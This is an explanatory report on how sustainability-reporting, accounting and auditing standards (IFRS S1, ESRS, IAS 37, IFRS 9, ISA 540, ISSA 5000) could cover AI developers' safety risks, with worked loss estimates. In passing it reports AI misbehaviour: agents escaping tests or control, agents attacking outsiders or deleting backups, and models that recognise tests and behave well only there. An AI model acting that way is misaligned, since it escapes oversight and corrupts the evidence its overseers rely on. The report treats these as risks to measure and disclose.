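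*UK SRS S1 General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information* (Department for Business and Trade, 2026) is the UK's version of the standard and follows the ISSB's text almost word for word. It requires a company that has invented its own metric to explain the calculation and its limitations, and to say whether an outsider has validated the metric. The company must also explain any change to a target. If a limit in a developer's safety policy counted as a target, the developer would have to explain any decision to relax it.

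### Where IFRS S1 is mandatory

The standard took effect for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2024, but it binds companies only where national law requires it, as Mondaq's *Government publishes response to consultation and final UK Sustainability Reporting Standards* explains. Turkey has required large companies to use its version since 2024. Japan is phasing in its own version, starting with the largest companies on the Tokyo exchange for years ending in March 2027. SoftBank should be among them. Because the standard covers risks that reach a company through its investments, SoftBank may have to consider whether OpenAI's safety problems threaten its own prospects.

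The UK published its version for voluntary use in February 2026. CMS's *UK Government Publishes Final Sustainability Reporting Standards* reported that the financial regulator was already consulting on requirements for listed companies. Hong Kong's stock exchange requires climate disclosures modelled on a companion standard, IFRS S2, but doesn't require all of S1. The SEC doesn't require either standard. Anthropic could still adopt S1 voluntarily, because S1 works alongside any accounting rules, including US GAAP.

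### The case for including AI safety

Under IFRS S1, sustainability-related risks come from a company's dealings with its stakeholders, society, the economy and the natural environment. A company depends on resources and relationships, such as skilled staff and loyal customers, and its activities can strengthen or damage them. The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S1* calls this description "intentionally broad".

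The board gives the example of a drinks company that uses water where it is scarce. If the company takes too much, it could run short itself, lose customers, or face new taxes or limits on its water use. An AI developer similarly depends on public trust and on governments' permission to operate. If its agents attack outsiders or its chatbot injures users, it may lose customers and face new restrictions. The standard also covers the effects of a company's products after it has sold them.

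### The case against

IFRS S1 defines "value chain" and "business model" but not "sustainability". In its reasoning, the board links the word to sustainable development and mentions UN agreements on climate change, biodiversity, oceans, desertification and human rights, but none on AI. It calls the relationship with these established ideas "pivotal" to understanding the standard's scope. A coding agent that deletes a customer's backups looks more like a faulty product than a sustainability problem.

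S1 can also be read too broadly. Almost every business risk involves customers, employees or society, so if S1 covered every such risk, it would become a standard on risk in general.

This objection is stronger for some AI risks than for others. The board's list includes human rights, and another of its examples is an electronics manufacturer whose suppliers may abuse workers. A chatbot that encourages suicide, or an agent that shuts down a hospital's computers, harms people at least as directly. S1 is better read as covering serious harm to people outside the company if that harm could affect the company's prospects. It is much more doubtful that S1 covers software faults that only cost customers money.

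A developer that decided AI safety falls outside IFRS S1 would probably still have to disclose that decision. Companies applying S1 must disclose the judgments that most affect their reports, including judgments about which risks to cover. For a company whose main product is an AI model, excluding AI safety would surely be one of those judgments.

### Unlikely disasters and losses that nobody is owed

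When a company judges whether a possible event is material, it must consider the range of outcomes and how likely each one is. It must also consider whether unlikely but severe outcomes are material "either individually or in combination". The standard gives the example of a company whose supply chain could be disrupted in several ways. Each may be too unlikely to be material on its own, but the total risk of disruption may be material.

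Suppose a developer identifies five separate dangers, such as a theft of its model or an attack by its agents. Each has a 1 per cent chance of forcing it to withdraw its flagship model within three years. If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is almost 5 per cent:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

IAS 37 requires a past event, and none of these dangers has happened, so adding them together would make no difference under that standard. IFRS S1 doesn't require a past event, and it also covers losses that don't involve owing anyone money, such as lost sales, delayed products and more expensive loans. Most of Cruise's losses after its robotaxi accident were of this kind.

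The company has to describe the effects it expects on its finances and give figures for them, as single amounts or ranges. It can leave the figures out if it can't separate one risk's effects from those of others, or if the figures would be too uncertain to be useful. It must then explain why and name the parts of the accounts that the risk could affect. A developer could therefore comply with S1 without putting a number on a catastrophe.

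S1 allows less secrecy than IAS 37, which has an exemption for disputes. Under S1, a company may withhold commercially sensitive information about an opportunity, but it may withhold material information about a risk only if the law prohibits disclosure.

The company must also use the same assumptions in its sustainability report as in its accounts, as far as accounting rules allow. If a developer stated in its sustainability report that it would probably have to withdraw a model within two years, it would have trouble defending accounts that spread the model's development costs over five years.

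### No AI metrics in the industry standards

When no ISSB standard deals with a risk, a company uses its judgment about what to disclose. It must consider the SASB standards, a set of 77 industry standards that the ISSB now maintains, though the UK made this step optional. The SASB standards date from 2018 and have no topic specific to AI, according to *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups.

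The SASB standard for software and IT services has some related metrics, including the number of data breaches, the number of users affected, and how long customers were without service. A developer would report a day-long chatbot outage, but the standard has no metric for how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice or how often an agent escapes from a test.

That is unlikely to change soon. The ISSB is revising the SASB standards, but it began mainly with mining, energy and food companies. In February 2026 it tentatively decided that the amendments would take effect 12 to 18 months after it issues them (ISSB, 2026). The agenda for the June *IFRS Sustainability Reference Group Quarterly Meeting* (IFRS Foundation, 2026) listed the SASB revisions, nature and human capital, but not AI. The board's next major proposal is voluntary guidance on nature, according to BDO's *ISSB to propose IFRS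 Practice Statement on nature-related disclosures*.

### What the European standards add

The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) use "double materiality", which means a company reports both the risks to its finances, as under IFRS S1, and its significant effects on people and the environment, even if those effects cost it nothing.

Suppose a chatbot injures people in a country where they can't realistically sue, and the news doesn't hurt sales. Under S1, the developer may have nothing to report. Under the ESRS, the developer would consider how serious the injuries were, how many people they affected and whether anyone could remedy them. A severe enough possible effect on human rights can be material even when it is unlikely.

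The EU now applies these rules only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in revenue, so a European developer with high revenue but few staff could avoid mandatory reporting. On 3 July 2026, the European Commission adopted a shorter set of standards for use from the 2027 financial year. BDO (2026) reports that the Commission also adopted a voluntary standard for smaller companies.

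The simplification kept double materiality. None of the European standards is about AI, but a company must add its own disclosures on anything material that the standards don't adequately cover. It could also report on AI under an existing topic, such as consumer safety.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Risk Dimension in Corporate Sustainability Reporting* (2026), a study from the University of Maribor in Slovenia, examined 20 sustainability reports from companies in industries that rely heavily on digital technology. It found that companies mentioned AI risks more often than before, but with little depth or consistency. They said too little about how automated decisions affect human rights and rarely described how they govern AI internally. The sample is too small to represent European business as a whole, and the findings predate the simplified standards. Still, they suggest that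 a broad duty to report doesn't by itself produce useful information about AI.

### Zhipu's and MiniMax's first reports

Zhipu and MiniMax each published a first sustainability report in 2026, covering 2025. Both followed the Hong Kong exchange's own code.

Zhipu's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), published under its English name, Z.AI, lists "Science and Technology Ethics and AI Security" among 22 material topics. Zhipu rated the topics by their financial importance and their effects on the outside world, much as a European company would. The report refers to IFRS S1 in its climate disclosures but not in its discussion of AI.

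The company says an ethics committee reviews its models before development and before launch. An internal team attacks the models to find weaknesses, and the company runs regular drills for security incidents. It prohibits the use of its technology in lethal autonomous weapons. Some of what it describes relates more to Chinese content rules than to AI safety risk. For example, the people who label its training data follow rules that reflect "core socialist values".

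Zhipu also says that it screens content against a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms. This figure shows how large the safeguard is but not how well it works. An investor would learn more from how often harmful requests get through and how much a serious failure could cost.

MiniMax included its sustainability report in its annual report. The sustainability report lists 24 material issues, including product responsibility, information security and responsible marketing, but none is called AI safety. The subject could easily fit under product responsibility, so the lack of that label doesn't mean MiniMax ignores it.

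AI safety could well affect MiniMax's prospects. Its AI products, which include the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, brought in $53.1 million in 2025, or 67 per cent of its revenue. If a major market restricted companion chatbots after users came to harm, the company could lose some of those sales without owing anyone compensation. IFRS S1 would require MiniMax to describe such a risk if it was material.

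### Partnership on AI's draft recommendations

Partnership on AI published its voluntary recommendations in July 2026 as a draft for companies to test. They follow the same four-part structure as IFRS S1, so a company can use them to work out what each heading means for AI.

| Heading in IFRS S1 | What S1 requires | What Partnership on AI suggests considering |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who oversees the risk, and how the company ensures they have the right skills | Which directors are responsible for AI, and what expertise they have |
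| Strategy | Effects on the business and its finances | The share of revenue from high-risk uses, and who is liable under contracts |
| Risk management | How the company finds, assesses and monitors risks | What triggers the board's attention or a public announcement |
| Metrics and targets | The measures the company uses, and its progress | Incident reports, audit results and measures of safety |

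The suggestions under strategy are probably the most useful to investors. If a developer said that 30 per cent of its revenue came from medical and military customers, and that it had promised to indemnify most of them, investors could start to judge how much one failure might cost.

The draft is weaker on measurement. Partnership on AI says that AI metrics are at an early stage and that many risks are hard to quantify. It suggests reporting incidents but doesn't define an incident precisely enough for investors to compare companies. One developer might count every escape from a test, while another might count only those that damaged somebody's computer.

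The draft also covers more than S1, because it includes effects on people and society for companies that follow European or other standards. A company using it for S1 would report these effects only if they could also affect its own prospects.

Partnership on AI has no authority over S1, so it can't settle whether the standard covers AI safety. S1 allows companies to consult the pronouncements of other standard-setting bodies, but Partnership on AI says it is not creating a standard, so its draft may not qualify. Companies may also consult what others in their industry disclose. If a few large developers followed the draft, any company applying S1 could use their reports as a source.

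## How could safety metrics be turned into estimates of loss?

To turn a safety metric, such as a rate of harmful outputs or a count of incidents, into an expected loss, a developer has to estimate how many people its model will hurt, how many of them will claim, and how much each claim will cost. Accounting rules allow it to record a provision for harm its model has already done, but not for harm it expects next year, however good its data are.

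### From use to cost in four steps

The calculation multiplies four figures:

expected loss = amount of use × harm rate × share of harms that become claims × average cost of a claim

The harm rate is the number of serious harms for each unit of use, such as a mile driven or a conversation.

| Link | Where the figure could come from | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | The company's own logs and bills | Good |
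| Harm rate | Injury reports, incident counts, safety tests | Good for driverless cars, poor for chatbots |
| Share that become claims | Insurers' records, past lawsuits | Thin for driverless cars, almost no history for chatbots |
| Cost per claim | Settlements and court awards | Long history for road injuries, very little for chatbots |

Safety metrics help mainly with the harm rate. The last two figures depend on victims, lawyers and courts, so a developer could measure its model perfectly and still not know what a claim would cost. In the cases described earlier, the amounts ranged from C$812 for Air Canada to the $243 million verdict against Tesla.

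Errors also multiply. If each of the last three figures could be three times too high or too low, the final estimate could be wrong by a factor of 27.

### Waymo can fill in most of the chain

The best existing data come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Per million miles, they were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that caused a serious injury or death, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and an estimated 0.21 for human drivers.

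These figures count actual injuries, and the number of miles is known. The American road safety regulator requires operators of driverless cars to report every crash with an alleged injury. Waymo calculates the rates itself, but it publishes the report numbers so that outsiders can check them. The comparison with human drivers is less certain, because people don't report all their crashes and Waymo has to adjust for that. A provision doesn't depend on the comparison, because the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars have avoided don't reduce what it owes to anyone its cars have hurt.

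Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) provides some evidence on the next link. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, found nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have produced about 78 and 26. At Waymo's current injury rate, that distance would involve about 17 injury crashes:

0.67 × 25.3 ≈ 17

Two claims from 17 crashes is about 12 per cent. This figure is rough because the injury rate covers a longer period than the claims and includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. Both injury claims were still open, and more could have arrived later.

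The share of crashes that lead to claims is lower when every reported crash is counted. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million miles. The Swiss Re study's 11 claims amount to 0.43 per million miles, or roughly one claim for every 13 crashes. This isn't surprising, since in 41 per cent of the crashes Waymo reports, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. A developer that treated every reported incident as a future claim would badly overstate its liability.

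Even Waymo has little data on the worst outcomes. Its figures imply only about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that count runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the measured rate to nearly three times it.

Actuaries deal with thin data by blending a group's own record with a wider average. The weight on the group's own record, which they call its credibility, rises with the amount of data. Jang found weights of only 0.12 to 0.46 for individual cities, so most of each estimate still came from elsewhere. A chatbot developer could use the same method for a new model. If its older models caused one serious harm per 10 million conversations, the new one has so far caused three, and the new record deserves a weight of 0.3, the blended rate is 1.6:

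(0.3 × 3) + (0.7 × 1) = 1.6 per 10 million

The method depends on the new model resembling the old ones. Jang warns that every software release changes the risk abruptly, whereas the population of human drivers changes slowly. A new chatbot may differ from its predecessor even more than one version of Waymo's software differs from the last.

### What tests of language models leave out

The usual measures for language models stop well before an injury.

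| Measure | What it counts | What a developer would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal failures | Dangerous test requests that the model answers | How often real users ask, and what they do with the answer |
| Factual error rate | Wrong answers to a set of test questions | How often an error matters, and whether the user relies on it |
| Incident count | Harmful events or near misses that somebody noticed | How much use produced them, and how many nobody noticed |

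If a model answers 2 per cent of dangerous requests in a test, and one real conversation in 100,000 contains such a request, then at the same rate it would answer 400 of the 20,000 dangerous requests in 2 billion conversations. Those answers would cause four serious harms if one in 100 leads to harm, or 40 if one in ten does. The developer has measured the 2 per cent and could estimate the number of requests from its logs, but it can only guess the share of answers that lead to serious harm, because logs seldom show what a user did after closing the chat. The 2 per cent may not carry over to real use either, since testers often choose requests that are unusually hard to refuse.

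Factual error rates have the same problem. A wrong date in a school essay and a wrong dose of medicine each count as one error, so a model could halve its error rate while causing more injuries.

An incident count is closer to actual harm, but converting it to a rate requires the number of runs. OpenAI's 80-plus losses of control during testing would be a rate of about 8% over 1,000 runs but about 0.0008% over 10 million. Because they happened in tests, the count also doesn't measure how often the models harm customers.

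The developer must also separate harm the model caused from harm that would have happened anyway. Across 2 billion conversations, some users will fall seriously ill soon after asking about their health, whatever the chatbot tells them. Waymo has an easier task, because its cars' sensors record the collision.

### How banks estimate losses on loans

Banks already turn small probabilities into recorded losses. Until 2018, banks that used IFRS recorded a loss on a loan only once there was evidence of one. IFRS 9, the IASB's standard on financial instruments, now requires them to record expected losses from the day they make the loan (Bank for International Settlements, *IFRS 9 and expected loss provisioning*, 2017).

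IFRS 9 doesn't prescribe a formula, but banks commonly use this one:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

The exposure is what the borrower will owe at the time of default, and the loss given default is the share of it that the bank won't recover. IFRS Community, a website for accountants, works through a five-year loan of 100,000 with a 3 per cent chance of default in the first year and an 80 per cent loss if that happens. The bank expects to lose 2,400, and discounting this by one year at the loan's 7.9 per cent interest rate gives 2,224:

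100,000 × 0.03 × 0.80 ÷ 1.079 ≈ 2,224

The bank immediately reduces its profit by 2,224, even though the borrower will probably repay everything. At first it counts only defaults that could happen within 12 months. If the risk of default rises significantly and is no longer low, it counts defaults over the whole life of the loan, which brings the figure to 6,722. If the borrower gets into serious financial difficulty, the bank also calculates its interest income on the reduced value of the loan.

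The bank uses the expected value, as a company does when it provides for many similar claims. The IASB staff paper *Feedback analysis* (2024) stresses that a bank must count a possible loss even if it is very unlikely. It also repeats an example in which a bank forecasts losses under different levels of unemployment. The central forecast alone gives a loss of 70, but averaging three forecasts gives 92, because losses rise more in a bad economy than they fall in a good one.

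A developer could use the same arithmetic. How much its model is used corresponds roughly to the bank's exposure, the harm rate and the share of harms that lead to claims correspond to the probability of default, and the cost per claim corresponds to the loss given default. But even with decades of default records, banks differ in how many scenarios they use and how they weight them, so two developers with similar models could reach very different figures in good faith.

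### Why a model gets no such allowance

A bank with $10 billion of loans and an expected loss of 1 per cent takes $100 million off its profit. The developer described earlier has the same expected loss, from a 2 per cent chance of losing $5 billion in an accident, but records none of it.

The main reason is that the bank already has an asset, the loan, and the allowance for losses reduces its recorded value. The IASB notes in IAS 37 that people often call this allowance a provision, but that it is an adjustment to an asset and the standard doesn't cover it. The developer would be recording a liability, but it doesn't owe anyone for an accident that hasn't happened.

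This explanation is incomplete because IFRS 9 also applies to some loans that a bank has promised but not yet made, and to some guarantees of other people's debts. A contract binds the bank in those cases, but a developer can usually withdraw or restrict a model before it causes another injury.

Timing is another reason. A bank that ignored expected defaults would report all its interest as income for years, including the part it charges to cover those defaults, and then report a sudden loss. A chatbot developer earns next year's subscriptions by providing next year's service, so the cost of next year's injuries belongs with next year's revenue. This matching works tolerably well for small, frequent harms, but much less well for a danger that builds up over several profitable years and then produces one enormous loss.

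### Why insurers can't save up for a catastrophe

Insurers in some countries once dealt with that problem by putting part of their premiums each year into a catastrophe provision, usually by a set formula, and drawing on it after an earthquake or nuclear accident. IFRS 4, the IASB's first insurance standard, banned such provisions for claims under contracts that didn't yet exist.

The IFRS Foundation has published the board's reasons and the opposing arguments. Supporters of the provisions pointed out that customers usually renew their policies, so an insurer spreads the risk over many years. They thought that reporting large profits until the disaster came gave a false picture of the business. The provisions also kept money in the company that it might otherwise have paid to shareholders.

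The board answered that an insurer owes nothing for losses after its current contracts end, and that nobody could measure the provision except by an arbitrary formula. Smoothing losses over many years would also hide how much past disasters had cost. If the aim was to keep insurers solvent, regulators could require them to hold more capital. An insurer could also set aside part of its equity, the shareholders' stake in the company, without reporting an expense or a liability.

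An AI developer could likewise earmark $500 million of equity for a future accident and explain why. This wouldn't change its profit or by itself set aside any cash, but the company could promise not to pay that amount out as dividends.

The IASB's *IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts* (2017) has replaced IFRS 4. It also excludes claims under future contracts from the accounts, but it includes possible disasters under contracts already in force. Suppose an insurer has covered a developer against accidents until the end of June, and at 31 December there is a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion claim in the remaining six months. Under the standard's general method, the insurer includes $10 million for that risk in its estimate of future payments, though it can use a simpler method for many short contracts. The developer records no liability for the risk, even though its model creates it.

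### Harm that has happened but nobody has reported

A developer can properly use the chain for injuries that its model caused on or before the balance sheet date but that it hasn't heard about yet. Insurers call such losses "incurred but not reported", and IFRS 17 includes them in the liability for past events. An AI developer isn't normally an insurer, so it would apply IAS 37, but it could still use insurers' methods.

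Say that people have 2 billion conversations with a chatbot during the year. One in 10 million leads to serious harm before 31 December, 5 per cent of those harms lead to claims, and each claim costs $3 million on average, including the claims that fail and cost little:

2 billion ÷ 10 million = 200 harms

200 × 0.05 = 10 claims

10 × $3 million = $30 million

If the developer has already recorded a liability for four of the claims, it must leave those four out to avoid double counting. The other six come to $18 million.

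Once a developer has a few years of claims, it can check the answer without using safety metrics. If 40 per cent of claims have usually arrived by the year-end and it has received four, it should expect ten in total (4 ÷ 0.40). This is likely to be more reliable than the chain if the model and its users haven't changed much. The chain is most useful in the early years, before the developer has this history.

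The harm rate is the figure that safety metrics help estimate, and a tenfold change in either direction completely changes the result. The last column uses the auditor's range of $50 million to $100 million for a developer with $10 billion of revenue.

| Harm rate | Harms | Claims | Estimated cost | Size against the auditor's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 million | 20 | 1 | $3 million | Far below |
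| One in 10 million | 200 | 10 | $30 million | Below |
| One in 1 million | 2,000 | 100 | $300 million | Three times the top |

If the developer knows the harm rate well, the estimate becomes more reliable as the number of claims grows. At the lowest rate, there is more than a one in three chance that nobody will claim, so $3 million is a poor prediction, though the amount is too small to matter. At the middle rate, there will nearly always be between four and 17 claims, costing $12 million to $51 million. At the highest rate, there will usually be between 80 and 120, costing $240 million to $360 million, so the developer could record that estimate with some confidence.

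Often the developer won't know the rate that well. If it thinks the middle rate has a 50 per cent chance of being right and each of the others 25 per cent, the average cost is about $91 million:

(0.25 × $3 million) + (0.50 × $30 million) + (0.25 × $300 million) ≈ $91 million

That is three times the middle estimate, and most of it comes from the worst case, much as bad economic forecasts raise a bank's expected losses. If the developer instead treated every amount from $3 million to $300 million as equally likely, it would record the midpoint, about $152 million, from the same evidence.

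Whether to record anything should therefore depend on where the harm rate comes from. A developer that has counted and investigated injuries for several years can probably make a reliable estimate, even if the range is wide. One that has only test scores and a guess about what users do next can fairly argue that this is one of the "extremely rare" cases in which no reliable estimate is possible. It would then describe a contingent liability, but would still have to assess any known injury separately. Under US GAAP, if the victims will probably claim and no figure in the range is a better estimate than the others, the developer would record the minimum of $3 million and disclose a possible further loss of up to $297 million.

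The calculation also assumes that the law makes the developer liable and that the harms are independent. If one unsettled legal question will decide all the claims, the developer has to judge that question first, as in the earlier case of the 10,000 customers with a standard contract. The harms may not be independent either, because one faulty update could hurt thousands of people in a week. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) includes both problems among the reasons why AI is hard to insure, because the law on liability is unsettled and many companies build on the same few models, so one failure can spread across industries.

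### When a metric changes the outlook for a lawsuit

A safety metric can also change how a company accounts for a claim it has already received. Suppose a user says a chatbot told him to stop taking his medicine, and the developer's lawyers put the chance of losing at 5 per cent. The developer may treat that as remote and leave the claim out of its notes. It searches its logs and finds that the chatbot gave 300 other people the same advice. The lawyers raise their estimate to 25 per cent, so the developer has to describe the claim in its notes if it is material.

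Next, an old test report turns up. The lawyers think that such a report is four times as likely to exist if the developer was at fault as if it wasn't. A 25 per cent chance means odds of one to three. Multiplying by four gives odds of four to three, or 57 per cent:

4 ÷ (4 + 3) ≈ 0.57

The developer now records a provision under IFRS, but under US GAAP it probably still only discloses the case. Lawyers seldom reason this formally, and the factor of four is a judgment, but the calculation shows how one test result can be enough to require a provision under IFRS.

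Good metrics, by contrast, can help a developer defend itself against a claim that it was careless. For example, they might show that its chatbot gives the advice once in 50 million conversations and that the developer fixed the fault within a day. They won't show whether this user received the advice or whether it made him ill.

### What a higher harm rate does to an asset

Harm that hasn't happened yet can reduce this year's profit if it lowers the value of an asset. When a company tests an asset for a write-down, it estimates the cash the asset will bring in over future years, and that estimate should include the cost of future claims.

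The health-app business in the earlier example has a carrying amount of $200 million. The developer expects it to earn $31 million a year for ten years before claims, and expects claims of $1 million a year. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, $1 a year for ten years is worth about $7.02 today.

| Harm rate | Yearly claims | Value of the business | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the expected rate | $0.1 million | $217 million | No write-down |
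| As expected | $1 million | $211 million | No write-down |
| Ten times the expected rate | $10 million | $147 million | Write-down of about $53 million, unless a buyer would pay more |

The most useful figure for an investor is the break-even point. The value falls to $200 million when claims reach about $2.5 million a year, so a harm rate two and a half times the expected one would eliminate the margin. If that could plausibly happen within a year, the break-even point belongs in the note on uncertain assumptions. An investor who had seen the developer's incident reports could then judge how close the developer was to a write-down.

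The same approach works for forecasts outside the accounts. If a developer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that regulators will suspend a model with $7 billion in yearly sales for a year, the expected loss of revenue is $140 million. If a worse safety record raised the chance to 20 per cent, the expected loss would be $1.4 billion. A developer could give this range in its management commentary or its report under IFRS S1.

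Tomei and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the expected return to account for the range of possible outcomes. The penalty is the standard deviation of the possible returns, a common measure of their spread, multiplied by a number that reflects how much the investor dislikes risk. Two developers might each expect a profit of $1 billion, with standard deviations of $100 million and $2 billion. For an investor whose multiplier is 0.2, the first is worth $980 million and the second $600 million. If both published only their average forecasts, the investor could not see this difference.

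### Warning levels in the risk narrative

When a metric is too uncertain to convert into a monetary estimate, a developer can still report it in the risk narrative and state the level at which it will act. Partnership on AI notes that numbers are often material only when combined with an explanation. For example, a developer could report that it receives about ten credible reports of serious harm a month, explain how it counts them, and promise a review if the number reaches 20. Investors could track that figure from year to year, which they can't do with a general warning such as "Our chatbot may harm users."

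If the true average stays at ten reports a month, random variation alone will push the count to the alert level of 20 in only about one month in 290. If the average doubles to 20, the count has a 53 per cent chance of reaching that level in any month, so the developer will usually notice within two or three months. An alert level of 15 would catch the doubling in the first month about nine times out of ten, but would also cause a false alarm roughly once a year.

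The developer should set the level that triggers a review relative to the model's use, much as Waymo reports crashes per million miles. Otherwise, growth in customers would trigger reviews of a safe model, and a dangerous model could go unreviewed because it lost customers.

Reaching the level should prompt the finance department to review unreported injuries, pending lawsuits and asset values, and the lawyers to check whether the risk factors still describe the harm as hypothetical. It wouldn't by itself require a provision.

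## Are safety metrics reliable enough for audited reports?

A developer that uses a harm rate to calculate a provision has to convince its auditor that the figure is reasonable. Auditors regularly accept very uncertain estimates, such as banks' expected losses on loans, so uncertainty alone doesn't rule out a safety metric. A count of injuries from real use can often support a provision, but a test score seldom can.

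### What the auditor does with an estimate

Auditors in most countries outside the United States follow standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), or national versions of them. The international standard for auditing estimates is ISA 540, and the American rules are separate but similar. The flowchart in *ISA 540 (Revised)*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), gives auditors three approaches, which they can combine. They can compare the estimate with later events, test how managers made it, or make their own estimate.

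The chatbot developer that expected ten claims costing $30 million shows how later events can help. It had received four of the claims by the year-end. If 60 per cent of claims usually arrive by the time the auditor signs its report in March, there should be six by then. If there are 11, the developer's estimate looks too low:

(11 ÷ 0.60) × $3 million = $55 million

The $25 million difference is below the auditor's threshold of $50 million to $100 million, but the auditor adds it to any other errors it finds.

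To test how managers made the estimate, the auditor examines the method, the data and the assumptions. IAASB's *ISA 540 Flowchart Three Testing Approaches* lists the checks, which the developer's auditor might apply like this:

| Part of the estimate | What the auditor checks | Evidence it might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Whether it suits the accounting standard and the arithmetic is right | The formula, the code that runs it, and the reason for choosing it |
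| Data | Whether they are relevant and reliable | Conversation logs, complaints, and the original reports behind a sample of the harms |
| Assumptions | Whether they are appropriate and agree with each other | The basis for the 5 per cent claim rate, and the harm rate used to value the same model's assets |

The auditor would trace a sample of the counted harms back to the original reports to confirm that they happened, and trace a sample of complaints forward to see whether the developer had counted them. The second check matters more here, because every missing harm makes the provision smaller. The auditor would also want to know who decides which harms are "serious", and whether that person's bonus depends on profit. Few auditors can judge a test of a language model themselves, so the auditor would probably need to hire an expert.

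If managers haven't dealt properly with the uncertainty, the auditor asks them to reconsider the amount or explain it better in the notes. If their response is still inadequate, the auditor makes its own estimate or range where practicable. If the evidence supports $45 million to $90 million and the developer has recorded $30 million, the provision is at least $15 million too low. A range of $3 million to $300 million would hardly limit what the developer could record, so the auditor would focus on whether the notes made the uncertainty clear.

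Learnsignal's *ISA 540 Auditing Accounting Estimates* explains that the auditor also compares earlier estimates with actual outcomes and looks for signs of bias. If a developer predicted ten claims in each of three years and received 15, 17 and 16, chance alone probably doesn't explain the underestimates.

### Checking safety figures outside the accounts

The audit opinion doesn't cover a harm rate in a sustainability report, but the company can hire somebody to check it under ISSA 5000, another IAASB standard. The standard applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, though companies can use it earlier. It is suitable for any sustainability topic, according to IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000, General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements*. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000* notes that practitioners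 who aren't accountants can also use it. A firm that specializes in testing AI could therefore do the work if it met the standard's requirements on ethics and quality control.

ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025) describes two levels of assurance that a company can ask for. Suppose a developer reports three escapes per thousand test runs. For limited assurance, the practitioner might interview the safety team, recalculate the rate and read a few logs. The practitioner would then report finding nothing to suggest the figure was wrong. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would also test the systems that record the runs and look for escapes that the developer's monitors missed, and could then state that the figure was right in all material respects.

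Even reasonable assurance would show only that the developer had counted escapes according to its own definition. If that definition covered only escapes that damaged someone's computer, the practitioner could approve a very low number for a dangerous model. Before accepting the work, the practitioner would have to consider whether the definition was suitable, and should refuse if the definition would mislead readers.

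Forecasts are harder to check. *Demystifying the Assurance of Estimates and Forward-Looking Information* (2026), by the global accountancy body ACCA, warns that they depend on judgment and on events the organization may not control. The practitioner can examine a developer's reasons for forecasting fewer escapes next year, but can't promise that the forecast will come true.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the evaluator METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence instead of verifying companies' existing claims.

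### Why test scores are weak evidence

The objections to safety metrics apply much more strongly to forecasts than to provisions, because a provision covers only harm that has already happened.

**Tests differ from real use.** A test score leaves out most of what turns an answer into an injury, as described earlier, and the test may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models, adds that many risks depend as much on the monitoring and procedures around a model as on the model itself. A developer can partly address these problems by basing its provision on injuries in real use, with test scores as supporting evidence.

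**Some models behave differently when they appear to be tested.** The experts who wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a model recognizes 80 per cent of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 1 per cent of the others and in 1 per cent of real conversations. The tests would show a rate of 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the true one:

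0.20 × 1% = 0.2%

A provision of $30 million based on those tests should have been $150 million. Testers can copy real conversations more closely and compare the results with logs of actual use, but they can't be sure that the model is unable to distinguish the tests from real use. Injuries that users report don't have this problem because they come from actual use.

**Results depend on the test setup.** A model that answers 2 per cent of dangerous requests may seem fairly safe. But if each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer:

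1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Both percentages describe the same model, so the developer should set the number of attempts, the instructions and the scoring rules before running the test, and publish them with the result. The auditor can then repeat part of the test.

**Past rates may not apply to a new model.** This matters less for a provision, because the developer already has records for the models that caused the past year's injuries. If it replaced its model in October, it needs a separate rate for each version. The problem is much greater when a company values an asset over ten years, since most of the models it will use in that time don't exist yet.

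**Rare disasters leave little data.** If a developer finds no serious harm in a million independent test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Over 2 billion conversations, that would mean 6,000 harms. With the earlier claim rate and cost, the bill would be $900 million:

6,000 × 0.05 × $3 million = $900 million

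An auditor shouldn't accept "no harm found" as proof that the provision should be zero, and no audit procedure can supply the missing data. But the accounts don't need to include an estimate for a disaster that hasn't happened.

### Why managers might prefer not to know

If the chatbot developer's managers adopted a narrower definition of serious harm that halved the rate, the provision would fall from $30 million to $15 million and pre-tax profit would rise by $15 million.

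Developers could gain even more by measuring less. A developer with three years of injury counts has to record the $30 million, while a competitor with only test scores may just have to disclose the risk in a note. In that case, the competitor reports a higher profit for a year or two, until the claims arrive. But the auditor can treat a failure to count injuries as a weakness in the company's controls, which an American listed company may have to disclose.

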